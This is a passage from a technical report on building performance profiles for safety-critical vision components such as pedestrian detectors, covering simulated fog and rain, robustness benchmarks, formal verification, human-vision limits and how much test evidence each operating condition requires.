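*J* is the clear pixel, *A* is the colour of the fog, *d* is the distance, *β* is now the density of the fog, and *t* is the share of the original light that gets through. If visibility means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps about 37% of their contrast when visibility is 150 metres and 5% when it is 50 metres. Unlike ImageNet-C's scale, this measures severity in a physical unit, metres of visibility.

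Even so, physical fog models can look convincing without being useful. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) built a physical fog simulator whose images people judged more realistic than those of an established simulator in 93% of 440 comparisons. They then trained detectors on fog from one of the two simulators, followed by real fog, and found that the more realistic images gave no measurable advantage. Similarly, the artificial snow that predicted performance in real snow so well looks quite unlike real snow.

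They also trained detectors on about 270,000 driving images, either clear or with simulated fog, and tested them on 1,140 images of real fog without further training. On real fog, the detector trained on clear images had a mean average precision of 0.065, slightly above the two trained on simulated fog (0.063 and 0.059). On simulated fog, the fog-trained detectors reached about 0.32, and the clear-weather detector's score dropped noticeably. A team testing only on simulated fog would probably have concluded that the fog training worked.

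This result is more a warning than a measurement of how realistic the simulated fog is. The real images came from another region, and scores around 0.06 are so low that the change of place and camera must account for much of the loss. The experiment also evaluates simulated fog as training data, which isn't quite the same as evaluating it as test data.

Rain is harder to simulate than fog because it changes more of the scene. In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) note that most rain simulators draw streaks but leave out puddles and reflections. They cite evidence that clouds and puddles hurt street-labelling models more than streaks do. Their simulator adds reflections, puddles and mist before the streaks, but it does not simulate water on the lens, which did much harm in the Linz recordings. A detector could therefore pass a test with realistic street scenes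 and still fail when a drop lands on the lens.

Some developers calibrate simulated weather against real images. *CrowdCC* measures two image features for rain and two for snow, and keeps each artificial severity within the range of the middle 80% of real images. *CrowdCC* acknowledges that this checks appearance, not whether models rank the same way in real rain. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset with three fog densities, advises validating any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

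According to *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), such a validation should check that the simulated drops have a realistic mix of sizes, that the simulation corresponds to a stable real rainfall intensity, and that the detector's results fall within the range seen in real rain. The last check matters most for predicting field performance. It requires some real images, but far fewer than testing every severity outdoors would.

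### What each test can be used to claim

| Test | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out test set | Performance on more images from the same source; a shortlist of models | The size of the drop in new conditions, or the order of close competitors |
| Broad, balanced set of corruptions | Which kinds of damage harm this model, and whether a new version is more sensitive to them | Performance in any particular place or weather |
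| Simulated weather, checked against real images | How performance changes with severity, within the range checked | Performance at severities or with effects nobody checked, such as drops on the lens |
| Labelled images from the conditions of use | Performance in those conditions, within sampling error | Performance in conditions missing from the sample |

With a small budget, a sensible way to test the pedestrian detector is to use the labelled real images to check the simulation at two or three fog densities. If the detector's recall and false alarm rate in simulated fog match those in real fog at each density, testers can reasonably use simulated results for the densities in between. If they don't match, the real images are the better evidence, even if there are only a few hundred.

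## How is a performance profile built?

To build a performance profile, a team repeats the same measurement under many stated conditions. The work has seven steps:

1. List the conditions the component may meet, using the ODD and a hazard analysis.
2. Choose a metric that reflects the danger.
3. Give each perturbation a severity scale, in physical units where possible.
4. Collect or generate labelled data at each level.
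5. Measure each class of object separately.
6. Plot performance against severity, with its uncertainty.
7. Check some of the results against real recordings.

Most teams will go round more than once, because a surprising curve usually means that they need more levels or another condition.

### Listing the conditions

An ODD covers circumstances that the designers planned for, such as rain and night, but rarely faults such as a loose camera bracket. To find such faults, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, going through the system part by part and asking what could go wrong and what would follow.

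CV-HAZOP is a ready-made checklist with 1,470 entries on how light, air, objects, cameras and algorithms can disturb computer vision. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) kept the 954 entries that a change to a single image can represent, then looked for software that could imitate them. Of 50 image changes in ImageNet-C and a popular software library, 45 matched the checklist, and 31 of those had a continuous range of strengths. Keeping one per checklist entry left only eight, so ready-made corruptions evidently cover a small part of what can go wrong.

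*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) starts from thirty factors that degrade car cameras, including manufacturing differences, ageing, scratches, darkness and the curve of the windscreen. It keeps the factors that change the brightness or position of pixels, and gives each a few states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. It also notes which factors go together, as when an impact knocks the camera out of place.

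The number of combinations grows very fast. Six factors related to everyday use have 144 combinations of states, or 108 after the dependencies rule out the impossible ones. There are five such groups of factors, and combining their pruned lists would give about 80 million situations.

One way to shorten the list is to drop factors that don't affect the component. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, give the example of a lane detector, for which road surface matters but air temperature may not. They advise recording each omission so that later readers know it was deliberate.

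A team can also cover every pair of states instead of every full combination. Sahu and Carlan measure this kind of coverage with *k*-projection coverage, where *k* is the number of conditions combined. The six everyday-use factors have 81 pairs of states, and a single test situation covers 15 of them, so a team can cover all the pairs with far fewer than 108 situations. A team can also use the measure to find combinations to add, but someone has to filter out suggestions such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, which is Sahu and Carlan's example.

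### Choosing the metric

The lane detector also shows how to derive a metric from a danger. Shahbeigi and colleagues start from the requirement that the whole car stay within its safe area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. They use the widths of the car and the lane to work out that the car's estimate of its sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 frames in a row. They arrive at a required recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 for the lane detector itself. Both matter because a falsely detected lane marking can steer the car off course as easily as a missed one.

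The paper's chain of reasoning is a better model than its numbers. One calculation in the paper gives a minimum accuracy of 0.973. The paper then relaxes this to 0.889 because of other safeguards, without working out how much those safeguards contribute.

For a pedestrian detector, distance belongs in the metric, since finding someone five metres ahead of a fast car is of little use. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues suggest a requirement of this form: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct position, under all conditions in a named set. This ties performance to conditions in one sentence, whereas the AMLAS guidance keeps performance and robustness requirements apart. (Hawkins, the lead author of that guidance, is a co-author of both newer papers.)

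*Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) measures performance as a distance, estimating how far away a detector can reliably detect an object, given one threshold for the quality of the detection and another for its probability. The distance tends to shrink as visibility worsens. A profile in this form would nearly answer NHTSA's question to Tesla about detection distances in fog and glare.

A profile should report false alarms and precision as well as recall. *AegisBench*, which tests detectors for aerial search and rescue, simulated sun glare on water. At the strongest glare, the recall of one detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 0.879 to 0.629, while its false alarms rose from 33 to 655 and its precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513. Recall does not measure false alarms, which lead to wasted searches.

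The benchmark also uses one confidence threshold per detector, chosen on clean images, for every condition. If testers adjusted the threshold separately for fog, rain and darkness, the profile would describe a setup that nobody will use.

### Giving each perturbation a scale

*AegisBench* gives the severity of low light in photographic stops, each of which halves the light. Its three levels are 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops below the original exposure, and someone with a light meter can compare them with a real evening. For smoke it uses optical depth, the product *βd* in Koschmieder's law. The smoke levels run from 0.36, where on average 70% of the light from the ground gets through, to 1.39, where 25% does.

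Each perturbation needs its own curve, because a physical scale does not make different perturbations comparable. At the highest level, simulated smoke and simulated dust produced images with almost the same contrast and a similar optical depth, but one detector, YOLOv11, had a recall of 0.391 in the smoke and 0.058 in the dust.

Blur should be measured relative to the size of the object. AegisBench sets the length of its motion blur in proportion to the frame, so the highest level is 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in the other. Most people in both datasets are about 32 to 96 pixels in size. Recall was at most 0.003 with the long blur and between 0.33 and 0.48 with the short one. A result for "severity 3 blur" would therefore be useless to someone with a different camera unless it also gave the size of the people in the image.

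The spacing of the levels matters too, because performance can fall sharply between one level and the next. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a classifier for crop diseases, was 99.57% accurate on clean photographs and 97.11% accurate at the second of five noise levels, but its accuracy fell to 67.33% at the third and 20.16% at the fifth. Someone who tested only the first two levels would have called it robust to noise. Once a rough curve shows a sharp drop, most of the remaining tests should go between the levels on either side of it.

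Tests of components that combine several video frames need perturbations that change realistically over time. *RobustSpring* (2025) generates frost that develops smoothly from frame to frame and differs between the left and right cameras, and snowflakes that follow paths through the scene. If software drew new snow at random for each frame, a detector could average it away more easily than real snow.

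### DeepCert

A team can find the severity at which each image fails, instead of testing every image at the same few levels. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that does this for image classifiers. A number *ε* between 0 and 1 sets the severity, and each perturbation has a formula that changes a pixel's original value *x* to a new value *x′*. Pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).

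Haze mixes each pixel with the haze colour *C*:

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C$$

At *ε* = 0 the image is unchanged, and at *ε* = 1 it is a plain block of colour.

This is Koschmieder's law with the same distance for every pixel, which is reasonable for a close-up of a flat road sign. It also means that *ε* has a physical equivalent, although the paper doesn't calculate it. With visibility *V* defined as before (5% of contrast remains), a sign at distance *d* has

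$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{\,d/V}$$

So *ε* = 0.7 corresponds to a sign 20 metres away when visibility is 50 metres.

The contrast formula stretches pixel values away from middle grey and cuts them off at 0 and 1:

$$x' = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{x - 0.5\,\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)\right)$$

At *ε* = 0.5, a pixel with value 0.5 doesn't change, but pixels below 0.25 turn black and those above 0.75 turn white. The image loses detail in shadows and highlights, as happens when a camera can't capture both the deep shade and the bright sun in a scene.

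Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$x'_{i,j} = \sum_{k=-K}^{K}\ \sum_{l=-K}^{K} \alpha_{k,l}\; x_{i+k,\,j+l}$$

The weights *α* add up to one and follow a bell curve centred on the pixel. The average extends *K* pixels in each direction, and *ε* is proportional to the width of the bell curve.

DeepCert first checks that the model classifies the clean image correctly. It then looks for the point of failure by binary search, halving the range of possible values with each test. Here is an invented image that fails at about *ε* = 0.65:

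| Test | *ε* | Model's answer | Failure must start between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | Right | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Wrong | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Right | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | Wrong | 0.625 and 0.6875 |

In the paper's experiments, the search stops when the range is narrower than 0.002, which takes nine tests. Trying every level in steps of 0.002 would take 500.

The failure points of all the images together give the accuracy curve. Accuracy at severity *ε* is the share of images that fail only at some higher severity:

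$$\text{accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of images with failure point above } \varepsilon}{\text{number of images}}$$

Suppose ten images fail at *ε* = 0, 0.15, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95, where 0 means that the model gets the clean image wrong. Accuracy is then 90% on clean images, 80% at *ε* = 0.3, 60% at 0.5 and 30% at 0.75. With thousands of images, the steps in accuracy merge into a smooth curve.

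### Results on traffic signs

Paterson and colleagues tried this on six small models that read German speed limit signs, using 4,110 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. The two best models, 3A and 3B, were convolutional networks, a standard design for images. On clean signs, 3A had an accuracy of 0.988 and 3B had 0.984, a difference of about 16 signs. In haze, 3A was more accurate for much of the range, but 3B overtook it above about *ε* = 0.7. With changed contrast, 3B was better.

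The ranking of the simpler models changed at milder levels of degradation. Model 2A was the most accurate of the four on clean signs, with an accuracy of 0.868, but others were more accurate with even a little haze. Model 2B performed fairly well in haze but badly under changes in contrast.

The authors conclude that the best model on clean images may be the wrong choice for a hazy place, and that a car that can measure haze could switch models. Their experiment is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a comparison of 3A and 3B. They trained each model only once, the curves have no uncertainty intervals, and a gap of 16 signs could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

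Separate curves for each class showed that one class of sign seemed almost immune to haze in both convolutional networks, which the overall curve hides. Both networks assign a completely blank image to that class, so its signs still count as correct when nobody could read them. Similarly, a pedestrian detector that reported a person in every foggy image would have perfect recall even if it could not detect people in fog.

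Individual failure points are also useful. In another class, several signs failed in very thin haze with model 3B but not with 3A. A developer can check what those signs have in common and collect more like them.

### What formal verification adds

Binary search assumes that a model which is right at one severity is also right at every lower one. On a CIFAR-10 picture of a truck, Paterson and colleagues found a model for which this was false:

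| *ε* | Model's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.05 | Truck |
| 0.072 to 0.15 | Car |
| 0.18 to 0.3 | Truck |
| 0.365 | Bird |

The search had returned a failure point of 0.365. It tested 0.5, where the answer was wrong, and then 0.25, where the answer was right, so it never tested any value below 0.25.

Formal verification can rule out such gaps with a proof. Paterson and colleagues used the solver Marabou, which represents the network as a set of mathematical constraints. The haze level *ε* becomes an unknown that can take any value from 0 to some limit *p*. The solver searches for a value at which a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If it proves that no such value exists, the model classifies this image correctly at every haze level up to *p*, including untested ones. If such a value exists, the solver returns it, as it did with the truck.

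Formal verification and testing gave the same failure points for all 30 traffic signs and for all of the 30 CIFAR-10 pictures except the truck. So testing is usually right, and a team without a solver can make it more reliable by trying some evenly spaced levels before starting the binary search. Steps of 0.05 would have caught the error on the truck. Some perturbations have a limited number of levels. As *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) points out, a simple blur averages over a square with a whole number of pixels on each side, so testers can check every size.

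Researchers more often use formal verification for a different question, namely how much every pixel may change, in the worst possible combination, before the model's answer changes. That is the right question about an attacker, but it is a poor guide to haze. These are the tolerances that Paterson and colleagues found for three of the signs with their two smallest models:

| Sign | Pixel change, model 1A | Pixel change, model 1B | Haze, model 1A | Haze, model 1B |
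| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No. 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| No. 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| No. 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

On sign 4, model 1B tolerates pixel changes three times as large as model 1A does, but it tolerates less haze. On sign 114, both models tolerate pixel changes of the same size, but 1A tolerates twice as much haze as 1B. Haze moves every pixel towards one colour, and the pixel changes a model is most sensitive to may be quite different.

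The main drawback is cost. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, verified part of an infrared wildfire detector that the manufacturer Elbit Systems is developing for aircraft. They first checked that making a fire up to twice as bright never lowers the network's score for it. With brightness as the only unknown, the solver dealt with each of 2,011 backgrounds within five minutes. The rule held for 56% of them and failed for 44%. (A lower score isn't necessarily a missed fire, because it may still be above the alarm threshold.)

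They then let four things vary together: the fire's position within a pixel in two directions, its brightness, and the amount of blur, which differs slightly from one sensor to the next. The sensor's manufacturer supplied the blur model and had checked it in the laboratory. They asked whether the detector would pick up the fire in every possible case.

| Result | Backgrounds | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
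| Proved | 548 | 27% |
| Counterexample found | 212 | 11% |
| No answer within four hours | 1,251 | 62% |

The set-up description lists 1,698 backgrounds, but the results add up to 2,011. Counterexamples took 44 seconds on average, and proofs took more than two hours. This network has about 92,000 parameters and takes crops of 25 by 25 pixels as input, whereas object detectors for cars have millions of parameters and process whole street scenes.

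Narrower questions can be much quicker to verify. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports checks that take under a second for driving networks, over ranges such as 50% to 150% of the original brightness. For a full pedestrian detector, testing remains the realistic way to build most of the profile. A proof about simulated haze also doesn't establish how the detector performs in real haze.

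### Using human vision to set the limit

An accuracy curve doesn't show how much fog a detector must be able to handle. Hu and colleagues propose using people as the standard, meaning that a change to an image shouldn't affect the component's decision if it doesn't affect a person's.

They first needed a common scale for different perturbations. Their measure of visual change is

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

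where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an established estimate of how much of the original image's information a viewer can still get from the altered one. If the change is invisible or improves the image, *Δᵥ* is set to 0. A value close to 1 means that almost nothing is left.

About 2,000 people then looked at photographs for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they contained a car. Each of the eight perturbations had 1,000 altered images, and five people judged every image. Hu and colleagues sorted the images by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, that point was *Δᵥ* = 0.84. The component must therefore be at least as accurate on frosted images up to 0.84 as on clean ones.

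A second requirement, consistency, is that the component give the same answers on frosted images as on the nearly unaltered ones, for frost up to *Δᵥ* = 0.91. Checking this requires no labels, so a team can use any photographs it has.

None of 13 image classifiers met either requirement with 95% confidence, but many came close. ResNet-50, for instance, had to reach 99.57% on frosted images and reached 99.07%. One model came first of seven in a standard benchmark test of JPEG compression, but fifth over the range that people tolerate, which includes much heavier compression than the standard test.

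The human limit is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. It is the point where a statistical test detects a drop in performance, so a study with fewer participants would detect only a larger drop and set the limit higher. A driver can also look for longer than the fifth of a second that participants had. Limits measured on one kind of image don't apply to another. With the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, the frost limit was 0.61.

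People crash in fog too, so they are also a questionable standard for safety. Their limit works best as a minimum. If a person can easily see the pedestrian and the detector can't, something is wrong with the detector, whether or not the ODD includes those conditions.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 14 corruptions, each ranging from the intact image to the loss of everything visible. They found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier benchmarks suggested. They also found that some corruptions affect people in much the same way as others, so a team may not need a new human experiment for each one.

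### A recent profile in low light

*AegisBench* is a good example of a finished profile. The table gives the recall of three detectors on 862 drone images containing 1,097 people. The 95% intervals come from bootstrapping, which means recalculating recall on 1,000 random resamples of the test images.

| Detector | Clean | 1.6 stops darker | 2.9 stops darker | 4.5 stops darker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
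| Faster R-CNN | 0.879 | 0.419 (0.389–0.452) | 0.077 (0.060–0.094) | 0 |
| RT-DETR | 0.888 | 0.260 (0.233–0.288) | 0.013 (0.007–0.019) | 0 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.891 | 0.184 (0.157–0.212) | 0.007 (0.003–0.012) | 0 |

On clean images the three are almost equal. At 1.6 stops their order is reversed, and the one that did worst on clean images finds more than twice as many people as the one that did best on them. The intervals at that level don't overlap, so the reversal is well beyond sampling error, unlike the reversal between the two traffic sign models.

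The intervals don't account for random variation between training runs. The benchmark's first YOLOv11 model had a recall of 0.184 at 1.6 stops, and two more training runs gave 0.200 and 0.234. A team that ships one trained model can ignore this variation, but it has to measure the profile again after every retraining.

The benchmark also reports average precision, which is calculated across all confidence thresholds, because zero recall might mean only that the threshold was too strict for dark images. At 4.5 stops, average precision was 0.001 or less for all three detectors, so a lower threshold would not have helped.

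Comparing detectors can also show whether the images still contain enough information to detect people. In a second dataset, taken from higher up, RT-DETR found nobody at 1.6 stops. Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people in the same images, so RT-DETR's failure at that level was due to the detector rather than the light.

In a check against real recordings, YOLOv11 found 2 of the 759 people in 300 night photographs taken by drones. This is consistent with the simulation results, but the photographs show lit city streets instead of countryside, and there was no daytime test in the same places for comparison.

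The real photographs were more useful for judging a repair. After further training on artificially darkened images, YOLOv11's recall at 4.5 stops rose from 0 to 0.188, but on the 300 real night photographs it found only 4 people, up from 2. Without the real photographs, the team could reasonably have concluded that the repair had partly worked.

### Combined perturbations

Each of these curves shows the effect of changing one condition, but a real flood at night combines darkness, rain and muddy water. A simple first guess at the combined effect is to multiply the fractions of recall kept under each condition. If a detector keeps 80% of its recall in rain and 50% at night, it would be expected to keep 40% on a rainy night.

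Such guesses can be too high or too low. In *SysNoise*, the losses from software mismatches roughly added up, but Karimov and colleagues found that noise did more harm to a detector with reduced precision. Fog and sensor noise are also likely to worsen each other's effects. The team has to measure at least the combinations that are both common and dangerous.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes such a case. When several extreme conditions occurred at once and a tree partly hid a stop sign, recognition of the sign stayed outside the acceptable range even as the car approached. The study recommends using breakdowns like this to decide where the ODD should end.

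A team can limit the number of combinations by starting from situations instead of lists of effects. *SpaceDG* (2026), a test of how well vision-language models answer questions about space, defines six mixtures based on real circumstances, including night photography, a distant view through haze, and movement with a wet lens. The benchmark's base model answered an average of 37.0% of the questions correctly across the six mixtures.

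When software generates the mixtures, it should apply the effects in the order they affect a real image: fog, water on the lens, sensor noise, then compression. If it added noise before the blur from a wet lens, the blur would smooth the noise away and make the test easier than real conditions.

### Searching for the boundary of acceptable performance

Even a modest grid can take a long time to test. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) studies an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along the middle of a runway. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so trying a patch of dirt at 400 positions on the lens would take 20 hours for just one patch size, one kind of light and one network.

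The SYSAI tool chooses simulator runs one after another. It fits a statistical model to the results it has and uses the model to predict performance under untested conditions. It then picks the conditions where a new result would be most informative, runs the simulator there, and updates the model. This produces a map of the conditions where performance is acceptable and the boundaries of those regions.

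The maps for dirt differed between two networks. The first performed very well with dirt in most positions but stopped working when a patch was in certain critical places. The second was worse overall but much less sensitive to where the dirt was. This profile therefore needs more than one row for "dirty lens", because the position of the dirt matters more than its presence. The paper doesn't report how many runs the search saved compared with a grid.

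He and Schumann also tested the networks on their own and as part of the whole aircraft. On their own, both networks made noticeable errors at some positions on the runway. In the whole aircraft, both performed satisfactorily because the steering controller tolerated those errors. A weak spot in a component's profile may therefore be harmless, but it is a reason to test the whole system under those conditions.

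A common way to choose the next test uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every untested condition. Suppose the required recall in fog is 0.80 and the model's predictions, with invented numbers, are these:

| Visibility | Predicted recall | Conclusion so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 m | 0.84–0.92 | Acceptable |
| 100 m | 0.73–0.85 | Undecided |
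| 60 m | 0.47–0.77 | Unacceptable |

The next test should be at 100 metres, the only level where the interval includes 0.80. A simpler rule, which *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) also describes, is to test where the interval is widest, regardless of the requirement. That would mean testing at 60 metres, where it is already clear whether the component meets the requirement. Both rules rely on performance changing continuously with the conditions, so they can work poorly where performance drops suddenly.

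The detector either finds or misses each pedestrian in a test image, so each result is only a yes or a no. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) handles such results by modelling the probability of a "yes". Its example comes from experiments on human vision, where the boundary separates changes people can see from those they can't. The same method could therefore help to find the limits of both human vision and the detector.

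A component may fail in several separate regions, such as fog at dusk and low sun on a wet road, and a search that finds one may keep returning to it. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) uses a search that rewards variety to address this. This search found significantly more distinct regions near the hazard boundary than a standard genetic algorithm or random search did.

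Any such search concentrates its tests where the component is close to failing, so their average result does not measure typical performance in fog or any other condition. The team still needs a fair sample of images from each condition to calculate the figures in the profile.

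## How much evidence does each operating condition need?

A fair sample of images from one condition, such as fog at dusk, gives only an estimate of the detector's performance in that condition. The uncertainty of the estimate depends on the number of independent trials. For recall, each pedestrian present is a trial, so a thousand foggy images with 30 pedestrians in them provide at most 30 independent trials.

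### The interval for one condition

Suppose the detector finds a share *p̂* of the *n* pedestrians in the fog images. The Wilson interval from the first section contains every true recall *R* that satisfies

$$|\hat p - R| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

If the true recall is *R*, the observed share stays within this distance of it in about 95% of samples. To check a requirement of 0.80, the team sets *R* = 0.80 and sees whether the condition still holds. A true recall of 0.80 drops out of the interval once

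$$n > \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.80 \times 0.20}{(\hat p - 0.80)^2}$$

| Observed recall in fog | Pedestrians needed to rule out a true recall of 0.80 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 62 |
| 0.85 | 246 |
| 0.82 | 1,537 |
| 0.81 | 6,147 |

A few dozen pedestrians may be enough in a condition where the detector does much better or much worse than required, but thousands can be needed where its performance is close to the requirement.

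### When the test finds no failures

Some requirements concern failures so rare that a test may not find any. If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The limit is where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

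because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Zero failures in *n* trials therefore support a failure rate below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a limit of one in a hundred, the exact number is 299 trials, and for one in a thousand it is 2,995, as Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, calculate for car detectors that use laser scanners. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) arrives at the same 2,995 for software that reads financial documents.

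Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient had during a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. Operating conditions are subgroups too, so three thousand successes in clear weather give no upper limit on the failure rate in fog.

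Each failure increases the number of trials a test needs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates learned control policies, reports that showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. Showing a rate below one in a thousand at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials with no failures and about 4,700 with one.

A large test can be planned to allow some failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) describes a stop sign detector for which the test must show, with 99.99% confidence, that it misses at most two signs in a thousand. With 100,000 test images, the detector passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs. A detector exactly at the limit would miss 200 on average, so to pass, a detector's miss rate in the test has to be about a quarter below the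 limit.

Developers can also tune a classifier to pass a zero-failure test, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers. A very low confidence threshold would let a pedestrian detector pass, but it would also cause constant false alarms. Patel and Jung's target limits wrong detections instead, and the thresholds that met a 1% limit in a new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Testers should therefore fix the threshold before the test and set limits on both kinds of error.

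### A thousand conditions

Five factors with four levels each, such as four kinds of weather and four levels of light, have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. At 2,995 trials per combination, the team needs about three million trials with no failures.

Even that gives 95% confidence only in each condition separately. If the true failure rate were exactly at the limit in all 1,024 conditions, about 51 would pass by luck. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the team can divide the 5% error probability by 1,024, a method known as the Bonferroni correction. Each condition then takes 9,923 trials, and the total is about ten million. (The number per condition only triples because it grows with the logarithm of the number of claims.)

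Ordinary driving also covers the combinations unevenly. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated test drives into classes by features of the road and traffic. In one version, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained three quarters of the segments. In the most detailed version, the drives covered only 26% of the possible classes. More driving of the same kind would mostly add data to classes that already had plenty.

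### Why video frames are not independent trials

Consecutive video frames show almost the same thing, so the three million frames that a camera records in 28 hours at 30 frames per second are not three million independent trials. *Pack and Detect* (2018) measured an average overlap of 94.4% between the areas that contain objects in one frame of the ImageNet VID videos and the next. If the detector misses someone in dark clothes in front of a hedge, it will probably miss the same person in the next frame.

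Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent trials. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the formula for *k* observations in a row:

$$k_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{k}{1 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{k-1}\rho(h)\left(1-\frac{h}{k}\right)} \approx \frac{k}{2\tau}$$

Here *ρ*(*h*) is the correlation between results *h* frames apart. The shorter version applies if the correlation fades exponentially over a typical time of *τ* frames. Ten minutes of video contain 18,000 frames. If the correlation fades over two seconds, or 60 frames, the 18,000 frames provide about as much evidence as 150 independent trials. Even 150 is too many for a claim about fog in general, because all ten minutes show the same fog through the same camera, and the correlation this causes doesn't fade.

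Patel and Jung measured how much it matters whether frames or recordings are counted as independent trials. They set a limit on the share of wrong detections among those their car detector accepts, and chose a threshold for rejecting uncertain detections in one condition, such as clear weather. They then tested whether the same threshold met the limit in another condition, such as rain. When they counted each frame as a trial, 168 of 240 tests gave a definite yes or no, and the rest were undecided. When they counted each recording as a trial, only 5 tests gave a definite answer, all for a lenient limit of 10%.

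One of their two datasets, nuScenes, had 6,019 frames for these tests, but the frames came from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. Only 24 of those recordings showed rain in daylight, and a limit of 1% requires at least 299 independent recordings. Patel and Jung point out that the recordings may not be fully independent either, because some come from the same car on the same day.

Dependence between frames also matters for safety, because a long run of misses is more dangerous than the same number scattered over a drive. If a detector misses each pedestrian in 20% of frames, independently, the chance that it misses a given pedestrian ten frames in a row is about one in ten million. If it always misses the same 20% of pedestrians, the chance is one in five. *The missing link* (2021), a method for arguing that a car's perception is safe, therefore links single-frame errors to sequences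 of errors separately for each condition. It treats position errors caused by rain or snow in the air as independent from frame to frame, which is plausible for falling drops but not for a drop that stays on the lens.

### How CUBICS counts evidence by situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a way to track the evidence in each condition as it arrives. They designed it mainly for data from shadow mode, in which a component runs in a real vehicle without influencing it. With such data, someone still has to establish whether a pedestrian was there, and their experiment uses labelled test images instead.

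The method first divides the ODD into situations. The team lists context factors, each with a few possible values, and each combination of values is one situation. For example, rain (yes or no), wind (low or high) and time (day or night) give eight situations. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation.

It then counts successes *r* and failures *m* in each situation *i*, and estimates the chance of success as

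$$E_i = \frac{r_i + 1}{r_i + m_i + 2}$$

This is the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed results. It corresponds to a Bayesian prior under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing.

CUBICS expresses the same counts in Subjective Logic, a system for reasoning with incomplete evidence. It splits the total into three parts that add up to one:

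$$\text{belief} = \frac{r_i}{r_i+m_i+2}, \quad \text{disbelief} = \frac{m_i}{r_i+m_i+2}, \quad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r_i+m_i+2}$$

The estimate *Eᵢ* is the belief plus half the uncertainty. The half is an adjustable "base rate", the success rate the team assumes before it has any data.

Sometimes the car can't determine which situation it is in. Let *qᵢ* be the probability that it is in situation *i*. For every situation, a success adds *qᵢ* to *rᵢ* and a failure adds *qᵢ* to *mᵢ*. If the car estimates an 80% probability that it is raining and the detector misses a pedestrian, the failure count rises by 0.8 for rain and by 0.2 for dry weather.

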